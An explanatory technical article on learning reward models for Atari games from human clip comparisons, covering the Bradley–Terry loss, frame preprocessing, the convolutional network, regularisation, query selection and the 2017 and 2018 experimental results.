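# Reward models learned from Atari pixels and human comparisons, and their recurrent and Transformer versions

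## Teaching a game by comparing clips

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a computer program by having people watch short clips of its behaviour and choose the ones they like better. A neural network, called the reward model, learns from those choices to score each moment of behaviour, and the program then practises to raise its scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Atari 2600 video games played from the screen image. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the decisive role the method later played in training large language models. The Atari version is smaller, and its parts are easier to study separately.

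### Reinforcement learning, with Pong as the example

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error inside an environment. In Pong, for example, the agent controls the right-hand paddle, a built-in computer player controls the left, and a ball travels between them. Much Atari research uses a software package called the Arcade Learning Environment. Its documentation page for the game, Farama's *Pong*, lists six possible actions, but in practice these only move the paddle one way, move it the other way or leave it alone. The agent gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball gets past its own. The reward is this change in score, which is zero at nearly every moment of a rally.

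A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually in the form of probabilities. For example, given a particular picture, the agent might move up with probability 0.8 and down with probability 0.2. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over a stretch of play. A discount factor, a number slightly below one, usually makes later rewards count for less. Much of the difficulty comes from delayed rewards. The stroke that wins a rally happens well before the point is scored, and Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) point out in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in some games thousands of steps can pass before the agent gets any feedback on an action.

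At each step the agent receives an observation, here a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels. The state is everything about the game that determines what happens next, whether or not it is on the screen. A single picture of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, so two different states can look identical. This is called partial observability. Mnih and colleagues dealt with it in principle by treating the entire history of screens and actions as the state. In practice they gave their neural network only the last four processed screens, called the frame stack, because a history of arbitrary length is an awkward input.

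The agent chose an action once every four raw frames in nearly all the games. The console draws 60 frames a second, so the agent made about 15 decisions, or agent steps, per second. A frame stack therefore covers roughly a quarter of a second of play. That is long enough to show a ball's direction and speed, but too short to include an event from ten seconds ago, which matters if the reward depends on that event. A reward is Markovian when it depends only on the current state and action, and non-Markovian when it also depends on what happened earlier.

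### Why hide a score that already exists

Atari games already have a usable reward, but learning one from people is meant for tasks that have no score. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Someone would have to write the reward as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the intention often leads to reward hacking, where the robot increases its reward without achieving the goal. If a person can perform the task, the robot can learn from demonstrations instead, but these are of little use for, say, a machine with many joints and a very non-human body. People can often still recognise good behaviour when they can't specify or demonstrate it.

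People cannot score every step, because an agent of this kind needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and they would have to watch all of it. A reward model avoids this by generalising from a small number of human judgements to the play that nobody watches.

Researchers test this method on Atari games, where they can check the result against the game's own score, the true reward. They hide the score from the agent, train it on judgements alone, and then see how many points it made. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues chose Atari for this reason in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), and also because the score can stand in for a human judge when experiments have to run quickly. Many games print the score on the screen, where a network could learn to read it, so Christiano and colleagues painted that area black.

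### The training loop

Their system consists of three processes that run at the same time, none of which waits for the others.

As the agent plays, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the sum of predicted rewards. At first the agent acts at random, as OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes, and the reward predictions are poor.

Meanwhile, the system sends a person pairs of clips from the agent's play. In Atari, a clip lasts 25 agent steps, about 1.7 seconds. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reproduces the screen, which has four buttons under the two clips: left is better, right is better, a tie, and can't tell. The database stores each answer with its pair of clips, except for "can't tell" answers, which the system discards.

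A separate training process keeps refitting the reward model, a convolutional network in the Atari experiments, to the stored comparisons and passes each updated version to the agent. Each update slightly changes the agent's rewards, which makes learning harder. The refitting has to continue, though, because the agent reaches situations that no earlier clip contained as it improves, and the reward model's predictions there are unreliable until somebody has judged them. Ibarz and colleagues use the same components but run them in repeated rounds of playing, labelling and refitting, after a first phase in which the agent imitates human demonstrations.

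Humans do a small share of the work. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison. In the main Atari experiments, they made 5,500 comparisons per game, covering at most 275,000 of the 50 million agent steps in a run, or about 0.5%.

The contractors' instructions matter for the mathematics that follows. They had to play the game for five minutes before judging any clips. They were then told to pick the clip "in which better things happen", going only by what they could see in it and ignoring how the agent had got into its situation, how many lives it had left and which level it had reached. For Pong, they were told to favour knocking the ball past the orange paddle on the left and to penalise letting it past the green one on the right. If the agent was already dead when a clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play.

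Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. With very short clips, people needed a while just to work out what was happening, but beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. The reward model learned more from each clip when clips were longer, but less from each frame, so the team aimed for the shortest length at which judging time became proportional.

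The idea of learning behaviour from such rankings was several years old. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had a simulated expert rank each whole run against the best one so far. They grouped sensor readings into clusters automatically and described each run by the share of time it spent in each cluster. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, published the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had a simulated expert compare pairs of short runs from a common starting state. They then inferred a target policy over hand-chosen features such as a car's position and speed.

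### From choices to numbers

A comparison contains no numbers, only a choice, and the reward model has to produce a number for every step. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $\hat r$ for the predicted reward at one step and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for its sum over all the steps of a clip $\sigma$. The model sets the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 at

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

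The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is one half when the totals are equal, and for the clip with the higher total it approaches one as the difference grows. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to give the chance that one beats the other. The formula is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who proposed it in 1952, but *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026) traces it to Zermelo in 1929.

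To fit the reward model, the training process minimises the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predicted probabilities match the answers people gave. With $p$ for the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1, it is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, y \log p + (1 - y) \log (1 - p) \,\right].$$

The sum runs over all stored comparisons. The number $y$ is 1 if the person chose clip 1, 0 if they chose clip 2, and 0.5 for a tie.

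Suppose the reward model gives one clip a total of 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82. The loss is $-\ln 0.82$, or about 0.20, if the person chooses the first clip, and 1.70 if they choose the second. If they judge the clips a tie, the loss is 0.95, and the network could reduce it to a minimum of 0.69 by making the totals equal.

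The size of the correction depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the totals. This slope is $p - y$, or −0.18 for the expected answer and +0.82 for the unexpected one, so the unexpected answer produces a correction about four and a half times as large. Because each total is a plain sum, the correction to the predicted reward is the same at all 25 steps of a clip. A single comparison doesn't show which moment decided it. This becomes clear only over many comparisons, as moments when the ball gets past the opponent appear repeatedly in preferred clips, while idle moments appear in both preferred and rejected clips.

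People also press the wrong button, even when one clip is obviously better. Under the plain formula, the predicted chance of such a mistake approaches zero as the gap between the totals grows, so one slip can produce a very large loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the probability in the example from 0.82 to 0.79 and limits the loss from any single choice to about 3.0.

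### What the comparisons leave open

Add a constant $c$ to the predicted reward of every step. A clip of $k$ steps gains $kc$ in total. If both clips have $k$ steps, the difference becomes

$$(\hat R(\sigma^1) + kc) - (\hat R(\sigma^2) + kc) = \hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2),$$

exactly what it was. With 25 steps and $c = 0.1$, the totals of 2.0 and 0.5 become 4.5 and 3.0, and the probability stays at 0.82. So comparisons between equally long clips cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. If the clips differed in length the constant would no longer cancel, and the longer one would gain or lose by its length alone.

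This ambiguity matters when an episode ends at the agent's death, because a positive constant then rewards the agent for staying alive and a negative one rewards it for dying sooner. Christiano and colleagues withheld all signals of lost lives and finished games, so the agent experienced one continuous episode. Every policy then collects the same constant, which makes the ambiguity harmless. They also shifted the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and rescaled them to a fixed standard deviation before the agent used them.

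Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They argue that people often judge a clip by something other than its summed reward, which they call its partial return. In one of their examples, a car is still racing towards a brick wall when the first clip ends, while in the second clip a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because only the scrape is penalised, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second. They propose modelling preferences by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. On human comparisons collected in a grid world, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did.

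It is less clear how far this carries over to Atari. Computing regret requires knowing how well an optimal player would do from each state, which is feasible in a grid world but much harder from the screen of a video game. The Atari contractors were also told to judge only what happens inside the clip, which encourages them to judge by partial return, and Knox and colleagues suspect that training and interface design can influence the kind of preference people express. The summed version remains the usual choice, and *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a model between the two, reports that most existing work uses it.

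### The synthetic oracle

Many published comparisons came from a synthetic oracle, a program that replaces the human annotator. It adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the larger sum. If the sums are equal, it records a tie, which happens fairly often in games where points are rare, since neither clip may contain any. The oracle compares clips instantly and for free, and Ibarz and colleagues used it to run most of their experiments without human annotators.

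The oracle is also an unusually good labeller, because it counts every point and always applies the same rule. It is programmed to judge clips by summed reward, so an experiment with it tests whether a network can recover a known reward from choices that follow that reward perfectly, and whether an agent can then learn from the network's version. Success with the oracle is not evidence that people judge clips by summed reward.

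### Networks that take in a longer history

For Atari, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the reward depends on the last four observations. In a footnote, they added that a partially observable environment may require a reward that depends on the whole sequence of observations, and they suggested modeling such a reward with a recurrent neural network.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a vector of numbers, its hidden state, so an early observation can still affect a much later prediction. A widely used version, the long short-term memory (LSTM), has learned gates that control how much of the stored vector it keeps, overwrites and passes on at each step.

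A Transformer processes the items of a sequence together and computes attention weights, which determine how much each item contributes to the representation of another. A Transformer reward model can connect a reward directly to an event many steps earlier, provided the event is in the history the network receives.

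## From four screen frames to a predicted reward

The Atari reward model turns about a quarter of a second of video into a single number. Fixed software processes the video first, which limits the information about the game that the network can use.

### Preparing the picture

A raw frame of Pong has 210 × 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers. Mnih and colleagues ran the same network on seven games, so the preprocessing had to suit all of them. Christiano and colleagues used the standard preprocessing steps that DeepMind had settled on by 2015.

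Frame skipping comes first. The agent picks an action, the emulator repeats it for four raw frames, and the agent receives a new picture only at the end. Neighbouring frames differ very little, so skipping them saves a lot of computation and loses little precision. However, Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues, in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, found that the length of the skip strongly affected success in all six games they tried.

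Skipping frames can make flickering objects disappear. The Atari 2600 could draw only a few moving objects at once, so many games draw some objects on odd frames and others on even ones. If the software kept only frames 4, 8, 12 and so on, an object drawn on odd frames would never appear. Max-pooling prevents this by keeping the brighter value of each pixel from the last two raw frames of each step.

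The software then converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. This leaves 7,056 numbers, about a fourteenth of the original, and the Pong ball is now only a pixel or two across. The last four processed screens form the frame stack, a block of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. At each agent step the newest screen enters the stack and the oldest leaves it, so consecutive stacks share three screens.

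The stack contains four screens spaced four raw frames apart, not four consecutive raw frames. The two fours are easy to confuse, and in *Frame skipping and preprocessing for deep Q networks on Atari 2600 games* (2016), a blogger working on a project with DeepMind's algorithm found the company's own descriptions "rather ambiguous".

Current software packages provide the same steps. *Atari Wrappers*, a documentation page for the reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, describes a single component that handles skipping, max-pooling, greyscale conversion and resizing, with the values given above as defaults. Stacking is a separate component both there and in Gymnasium, a widely used toolkit of environments. A programmer who omits it will train the reward model on single frames.

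### What four screens add to one

Suppose the newest screen shows the Pong ball at column 60 of 84, with the agent's green paddle a little further to the right. If the ball was at columns 48, 52 and 56 in the three earlier screens, it is moving right at four columns per step and will soon reach the paddle. If it was at 72, 68 and 64, the agent has just returned it. Only the earlier screens show which way the ball is moving.

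Max-pooling weakens this contrast slightly. It merges two raw frames, so a fast ball can appear as a short streak along its line of motion. The streak does not show which end came first, so the direction is still missing from a single screen.

A convolutional network can extract the ball's direction with simple arithmetic because its first layer has separate weights for each of the four screens. A filter that subtracts the oldest screen from the newest gives a positive value where the ball is now and a negative value where it used to be. The network has to learn this filter, or something equivalent, during training.

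Reward depends on this short history too. Just after a point in Pong, the court is briefly empty. A single frame of the empty court doesn't show who scored, but a stack whose older frames show the ball at the left edge indicates that the agent did. Those frames leave the stack a few steps later, so an event from several seconds ago can affect the prediction only if the screen still shows some result of it.

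The console runs at 60 frames a second. Four agent steps last 4 × 4 = 16 raw frames, or about 0.27 seconds. The oldest and newest screens in the stack are 12 raw frames apart, or 0.2 seconds. A clip of 25 steps lasts 100 raw frames, or about 1.7 seconds.

The person watches the whole clip and gives one answer. The reward model goes through the clip one four-screen stack at a time, making 25 separate predictions from overlapping stacks, and the training process adds them up. With ordinary stacking, the first prediction also uses three screens from just before the clip began.

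### Hiding the score and the end of the game

If the score were visible, the reward model could fit the comparisons well just by predicting a high reward whenever the digits change. The experiment would then not show whether comparisons can teach a network to recognise good play.

Other parts of the screen besides the digits can reveal the reward, so Christiano and colleagues also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game. Ibarz and colleagues explain that Enduro awards points continuously at a rate proportional to the car's speed, so its speedometer nearly displays the reward.

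Ibarz and colleagues accidentally masked the score slightly differently in their human demonstrations and in the agent's own screens. In the games that relied most on demonstrations, this mismatch reduced the agent's score to zero. Seals, a library of test environments for reward learning, now includes ready-made masking that can black out any rectangular regions a programmer specifies. According to HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases*, the developers' list of changes, the library masks the score in seven Atari games.

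The end of a game also gives the agent information, because it usually means the player has died. Any constant positive reward then teaches the agent to stay alive. The developers of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning and imitation algorithms, warn that this can make a method look much better than it is. In two common tests, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a mountain, an algorithm can succeed by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. Their library therefore stops with an error by default if episodes vary in length.

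Because Christiano and colleagues withheld this signal, they had to discourage dying in another way. They told their contractors that getting shot or hitting an enemy was "very bad" in the games where this can happen. For the synthetic oracle, they replaced the end of an episode with a penalty in every game except Pong. In both cases, the agent could learn only through the reward model that dying is bad.

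### The network, layer by layer

The prepared stack enters a convolutional neural network. A convolutional layer consists of small filters that slide across the picture. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its learned weights and outputs the sum. The stride is the distance a filter moves between positions. Because a filter uses the same weights everywhere, it can detect a ball in any part of the court without learning each location separately.

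Christiano and colleagues used four such layers with 16 filters each, followed by a layer of 64 units and a single output. They give the filter sizes and strides but do not state the padding, meaning whether the software adds a border of zeros around the picture. Without padding, a layer with input width $n$, filter width $f$ and stride $s$ has an output width of

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n - f}{s} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

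For the first layer, this is $\lfloor (84-7)/3 \rfloor + 1 = 26$. The remaining sizes and the number of learned parameters follow in the same way.

| Layer | Filter and stride | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame stack | | 84 × 84 × 4 | |
| Convolution 1 | 7 × 7, stride 3 | 26 × 26 × 16 | 3,152 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5, stride 2 | 11 × 11 × 16 | 6,416 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 × 3, stride 1 | 9 × 9 × 16 | 2,320 |
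| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3, stride 1 | 7 × 7 × 16 | 2,320 |
| Fully connected | | 64 | 50,240 |
| Predicted reward | | 1 | 65 |

The network has about 64,500 parameters, excluding the few used for batch normalisation. If the layers did pad their inputs, the last convolution would produce a 14 × 14 grid instead of 7 × 7, and the network would have about 215,000 parameters. Either way, it is tiny by modern standards, and most of its parameters are in the fully connected layer.

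Each filter in the first layer covers a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in all four screens, so it has 7 × 7 × 4 = 196 weights, plus one added constant. These filters can respond to edges, small objects and local movement. Later layers combine the responses over wider areas. Each position in the final 7 × 7 grid depends on a patch of 43 by 43 pixels, about half the width of the screen.

The fully connected layer then combines all the positions. It has separate weights for each one, so it can respond differently to a ball at the left edge than to a ball at the right edge. In Pong, the edge the ball reaches determines who wins the point. The last unit adds up the 64 results with learned weights, and its output can be positive or negative.

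After each convolution, a leaky rectified linear unit leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Without a nonlinear step like this, several layers in a row would be equivalent to a single linear function. Batch normalisation rescales each filter's outputs to a similar range, which makes training more stable.

This input does not include the agent's action, although Christiano and colleagues define reward in general as a function of observation and action. Ibarz and colleagues tried adding the action but left it out because it did not improve performance. One likely reason is that the effects of a move soon appear on the screen. The people making the comparisons also judged only what they saw, so an observation-only model receives much the same information as they did. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues removed the usual penalty for large motor forces from their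 simulated robot tasks because a person watching the video cannot see the forces.

### How one answer reaches 25 predictions

Training has to turn a person's single answer into corrections to 25 predicted rewards in each clip. Write $\hat r^1_t$ and $\hat r^2_t$ for the predictions at step $t$ of the two clips. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their totals:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{25} \hat r^1_t - \sum_{t=1}^{25} \hat r^2_t, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

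The slope of $p$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $p(1-p)$. Applying the chain rule to the cross-entropy loss for one comparison gives

$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{d\Delta} = -\left[\frac{y}{p} - \frac{1-y}{1-p}\right] p(1-p) = p - y.$$

Each prediction in the first clip enters $\Delta$ with a factor of $+1$, and each prediction in the second with a factor of $-1$. So for every step $t$,

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \hat r^1_t} = p - y, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \hat r^2_t} = -(p - y).$$

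The step number does not appear on the right-hand side, so if the person prefers the first clip, training pushes all 25 of its predictions up with equal force and all 25 in the other clip down. The step where the agent scored gets no more credit than a step where the ball was crossing the middle of the screen.

The network can still find the decisive moment, because similar stacks share the same weights. Suppose that a much simpler reward model has just three weights, one for each kind of step in Pong, and that a person prefers clip A to clip B and then clip C to clip D. The clips contain these numbers of steps:

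| Kind of step | A | B | C | D | (A − B) + (C − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scores | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Ball moving left | 14 | 10 | 9 | 14 | −1 |
| Ball moving right | 10 | 15 | 15 | 11 | −1 |

The first comparison alone is misleading. Clip A has four more leftward steps than clip B but only one more scoring step, so the weight for leftward movement rises four times as much as the weight for scoring. The second comparison lowers the weight for leftward movement again. If the corrections are small enough that $p$ stays near one half, scoring is the only feature whose weight has risen overall after the two comparisons. Over hundreds of comparisons, the scoring differences keep adding up, while the differences in ordinary movement largely cancel.

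This cancelling does not work for things that regularly happen together. The ball always travels left just before the agent scores, so the last steps of its journey usually appear in the same clip as the point and gain predicted reward along with it. Clips that end before the ball gets past the opponent help to separate the approach from the point, but rarely perfectly. In their robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues noticed that the reward model also gave positive reward to behaviour that usually came before high reward, which may have made the task easier for the agent to learn.

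### Few comparisons, many parameters

A run with 5,500 comparisons provides about one answer for every 12 parameters, and each answer carries very little information. With so little data, the network can overfit, meaning it memorises accidental details of the clips and then predicts poorly on new ones. Christiano and colleagues took several precautions against this.

Dropout, the simplest of these methods, sets a random share of each convolutional layer's outputs to zero during training, half of them in the 2017 system. The network therefore cannot depend on a single filter, such as one that happens to recognise an irrelevant arrangement of blocks in a preferred clip.

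L2 regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which favours smaller weights and smoother predictions. The network can memorise its training data if the penalty is too weak, and can't learn at all if it is too strong. The right strength changes as comparisons accumulate, so Christiano and colleagues adjusted it automatically. They held some comparisons out of training as a validation set and tried to keep the loss on this set between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. In Ibarz and colleagues' version, the penalty rises when the validation loss is more than 50 per cent above the training loss and falls when it is less than 10 per cent above. It changes by 0.1 per cent at each training step, so doubling takes about 700 steps.

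The third measure deals with wrong answers. Ibarz and colleagues give the formula for the assumption that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time:

$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05.$$

The 0.05 is there because half of the random answers favour each clip. For the earlier example, $0.9 \times 0.82 + 0.05$ is about 0.79.

The effect on learning is larger than this small change suggests. Let $q$ be the probability that the plain Bradley–Terry model gives to the clip the person actually chose. Without the assumption, the strength of the correction at each step is $1 - q$. With it, the strength becomes

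$$\frac{0.9\,q(1-q)}{0.9\,q + 0.05}.$$

Suppose one clip is obviously better, with a total 5 points higher, and the person presses the wrong button. Then $q$ is about 0.007. The plain formula produces a correction of 0.99, close to the largest possible, while the adjusted formula produces 0.11, so the mistake loses almost nine tenths of its influence. The drawback is that a correct answer also loses influence if the reward model gives it a very low probability.

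If 10 per cent of answers are random, only 5 per cent are wrong, because half of the guesses are right by chance. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5 to 10 per cent in their experiments with people, so the assumed error rate was at the low end of that range.

### The scale of the reward

Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but affects how an agent learns, because the usual settings for update size and exploration suit a particular reward scale. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the reward model's predictions in Atari to a standard deviation of 0.05, which let them keep the settings they used with the real game reward.

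Game rewards are mostly zero, so their standard deviation can also be this small. For example, it is about 0.05 in a game that awards one point about every 400 steps, or once in 27 seconds. Ibarz and colleagues chose the same value by experiment and found it important for stable training. They recalculated the scaling every 100,000 agent steps, using all the clips in their store of comparisons, and shifted the mean to zero at the same time.

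### When to ask, and what to keep

The agent's play changes during training, so the timing of the comparisons matters. Christiano and colleagues collected the first 500 comparisons from an untrained agent and trained the reward model on them for 200 passes before reinforcement learning began. They did this because an agent that starts by following an untrained reward model may learn a bad policy and never recover.

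After that, they asked for comparisons at a declining rate, roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000},$$

where $T$ is the amount of training so far. The rate halves by five million and falls to a tenth by 45 million. Ibarz and colleagues used the same formula with $T$ in agent steps and collected 6,300 comparisons after the first 500. By this formula, about 1,800 of these fall in the first five million steps and only about 250 in the last five million of a 50-million-step run.

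The early comparisons quickly give the agent a usable reward, and the later ones keep the reward model up to date as the agent improves. Christiano and colleagues could follow the schedule only approximately when they used human contractors, who worked at uneven rates.

The team also limited training to the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old answers would not crowd out new ones about the agent's current play. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, the first 2,500 had dropped out, including all 500 from random play. Training processed about one comparison for every 10 agent steps, or about five million over a full run, counting repeats. It therefore used each of the 5,500 comparisons about 900 times on average, which helps explain why the team needed so many precautions against memorising.

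### Choosing which clips to show

People's time is limited, so it would help to ask them only about pairs that teach the reward model something new. Christiano and colleagues tried to find such pairs with an ensemble, a group of three reward models with the same architecture. They trained each model on a different random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the full collection. Such a sample misses about 1/e, or 37 per cent, of the collection, and they held out the same share as each model's validation set. They rescaled each model's predictions separately, then averaged them to get the agent's reward.

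To choose which pairs of clips to ask about, the system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the person's choice, and kept the pairs with the highest variance among the predictions. If the three models give the first clip a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 probability of being chosen, they disagree strongly, and the person's answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. Such disagreement often comes from a lack of data. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero and the pair is unlikely to be selected, even though none of the models can predict the choice.

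Christiano and colleagues called this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made performance worse than choosing pairs at random. Three networks trained on heavily overlapping data can easily make the same mistake and so not disagree about it. They may also disagree about pairs because the clips are confusing, in which case a person's answer teaches them little. Christiano and colleagues would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be before asking for it, but left this to future work.

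### A simpler version in 2018

Ibarz and colleagues kept the convolutional network and the clip length but replaced the ensemble with a single reward model. In their tests, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, and training several networks slowed down the updates. They therefore chose pairs at random, and they kept every comparison until the end of the run.

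They relied more heavily on regularisation. They added random noise to the pixels, with an amplitude of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so that the network could not depend on exact pixel values. They also penalised the square of each predicted reward. Adding the same constant to every prediction does not change the comparison loss, so comparisons alone cannot determine that constant. The penalty does, because it is lowest when the average prediction is zero. They applied dropout to whole filters at a time, with a setting of 0.8, but do not say whether this is the share kept or the share dropped.

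In each round of training, the agent played for 100,000 steps with a fixed reward model. The reward model then trained on 6,250 batches of 16 comparisons, or one comparison per agent step, which is ten times the rate in the 2017 system. With the synthetic oracle, new answers arrived after every round. Human annotators answered about every six hours, or every 12 rounds, so the agent could take more than a million steps before anyone judged its newest behaviour.

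The agent was also a different type, which stored up to a million past steps and learned from them repeatedly. Ibarz and colleagues used the current reward model to recalculate a step's reward each time the agent reused it, rather than storing the reward. Correcting the reward model therefore also changed what the agent learned from old steps.

Letting the agent and the reward model share weights destabilised training. The idea was to spare them from each learning from scratch to recognise the same balls and paddles. Starting from convolutional layers trained on ordinary photographs gave slight gains in a few games, and later researchers tested such pretrained encoders more widely.

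### A current implementation

Readers can try the method with the imitation library's *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons on Atari*, a tutorial with complete code for the game Asteroids. The code prepares the screens as described above, stacks four of them, and trains a convolutional reward model on randomly chosen pairs of 10-step clips, with a synthetic oracle supplying the preferences. The library follows the 2017 algorithm, according to *Preference Comparisons*, its page on the method.

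The tutorial only demonstrates that the parts fit together. To keep it short, its developers use just 15 comparisons, and the trained reward model predicts 7 of them correctly, about as many as guessing would. For real training, they advise much longer episodes, larger batches and rescaled rewards. The code hides the ends of games but not the score, which a serious experiment would also need to mask.

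Several defaults in the imitation library also differ from the published Atari systems. Its reward model receives the agent's action unless the user turns this off. Its standard convolutional network uses 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, and it has no dropout. The network then averages each filter's output over the whole screen, whereas the 2017 network kept a grid of positions. Averaging discards most of the information about where something happened. This could matter in a game like Pong, where the agent gains a point if the ball leaves at one edge of the screen and loses a point if it leaves at the other.

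Other parts of the 2017 recipe are available as settings. The training module of imitation provides the declining schedule and the long first round of reward training by default. The user can add a limit on stored comparisons, an ensemble that selects pairs by disagreement, and an assumed rate of random answers, which is zero by default. Unlike the one in 2017, the synthetic oracle draws its answers at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picks the clip with the lower score. The library has no built-in way to collect comparisons from people, so a user who wants them has to write that part.

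## How well agents played without seeing the score

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on seven Atari games. In each game they trained one agent on 5,500 human comparisons, several on comparisons from the synthetic oracle, and several directly on the game's score. The human results come from a single run per game, while the others are averages over three runs. Scores can vary a lot between runs with different random seeds, so a small gap between the human and synthetic results may be luck.

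Atari games count points on very different scales, so researchers often compare a score with the averages for random play and for a professional human player. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists these averages as −20.7 and 14.6 in Pong, 1.7 and 30.5 in Breakout, 164 and 13,455 in Q\*bert, and 68 and 42,055 in Seaquest.

### Seven games in 2017

With the synthetic oracle, 3,300 comparisons were enough for agents to match or nearly match those trained on the score in Pong and BeamRider, a shooting game. In Seaquest, a submarine game, and Q\*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the agents learned more slowly but eventually came close to that level. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and Space Invaders, they never reached it but still improved a good deal. They often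 cleared the first level of Space Invaders, and they scored about 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough comparisons.

In most games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human comparisons gave results similar to 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human comparisons may have done worse because contractors made mistakes, because different contractors judged the same run by different standards, or because they worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate the comparisons on a narrow part of the agent's experience. The experiment does not separate these causes.

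Q\*bert was the clearest failure. With human comparisons, the agent never learned to beat the first level, although with synthetic ones it eventually came close to the results of ordinary training. The team thought that the short clips, which lasted 1.7 seconds, might be confusing and hard to judge. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because there was only one run.

In Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did much better than the one trained on the true score. The player has to overtake other cars, which the team's agent rarely managed by random exploration, so it learned little from the score or from the oracle. The contractors tended to prefer any clip in which the car made progress towards overtaking, so the agent trained on their comparisons received some reward before it had passed anyone. It performed about as well as a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate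 how much future reward each action will bring.

### Driving level with the other cars

Christiano and colleagues also trained an agent in Enduro to stay level with the other cars, a goal that the score does not measure. They gave the feedback themselves, making about 1,300 comparisons over 4 million frames of play, and kept all the settings from the earlier experiments.

In Enduro, the agent learned to drive almost exactly level with other cars for a substantial part of each episode, but "it gets confused by changes in background". The game's scenery changes with snow, fog and nightfall, and the reward model had apparently not learned to ignore this. The task had no true reward, so the team could only judge the agent by watching it drive. This is weaker evidence than a score, but people would need the method for tasks like this one, where no score exists.

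### What a run cost

Training took about a day on a machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, which cost about $25 at a rental price of $700 a month. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing and human labor cost similar amounts, and the team concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns.

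These figures cover one successful run at 2017 prices. They leave out failed runs and the time needed to get the system working, which can cost far more.

### Comparisons against numbers, and clips against single frames

A comparison carries less information than a number. To test how much the method loses by using comparisons, Christiano and colleagues had the oracle report the total true reward of each clip instead. They trained the reward model to predict that total by minimising the squared error, and left the rest of the system unchanged.

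On simulated robots, training on comparisons worked much better than training on numerical rewards. The rewards vary widely in size, which makes them hard to predict. A comparison only requires the network to put two clips in the right order. In Atari, the team clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1, so gains of 10 and 100 points both counted as 1, and the network mostly had to predict whether a reward was positive or negative. The two methods gave clearly different results in individual games, but neither was better overall.

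The oracle's numbers were exact, however, so on Atari the case for comparisons depends mainly on people's difficulty in giving consistent scores.

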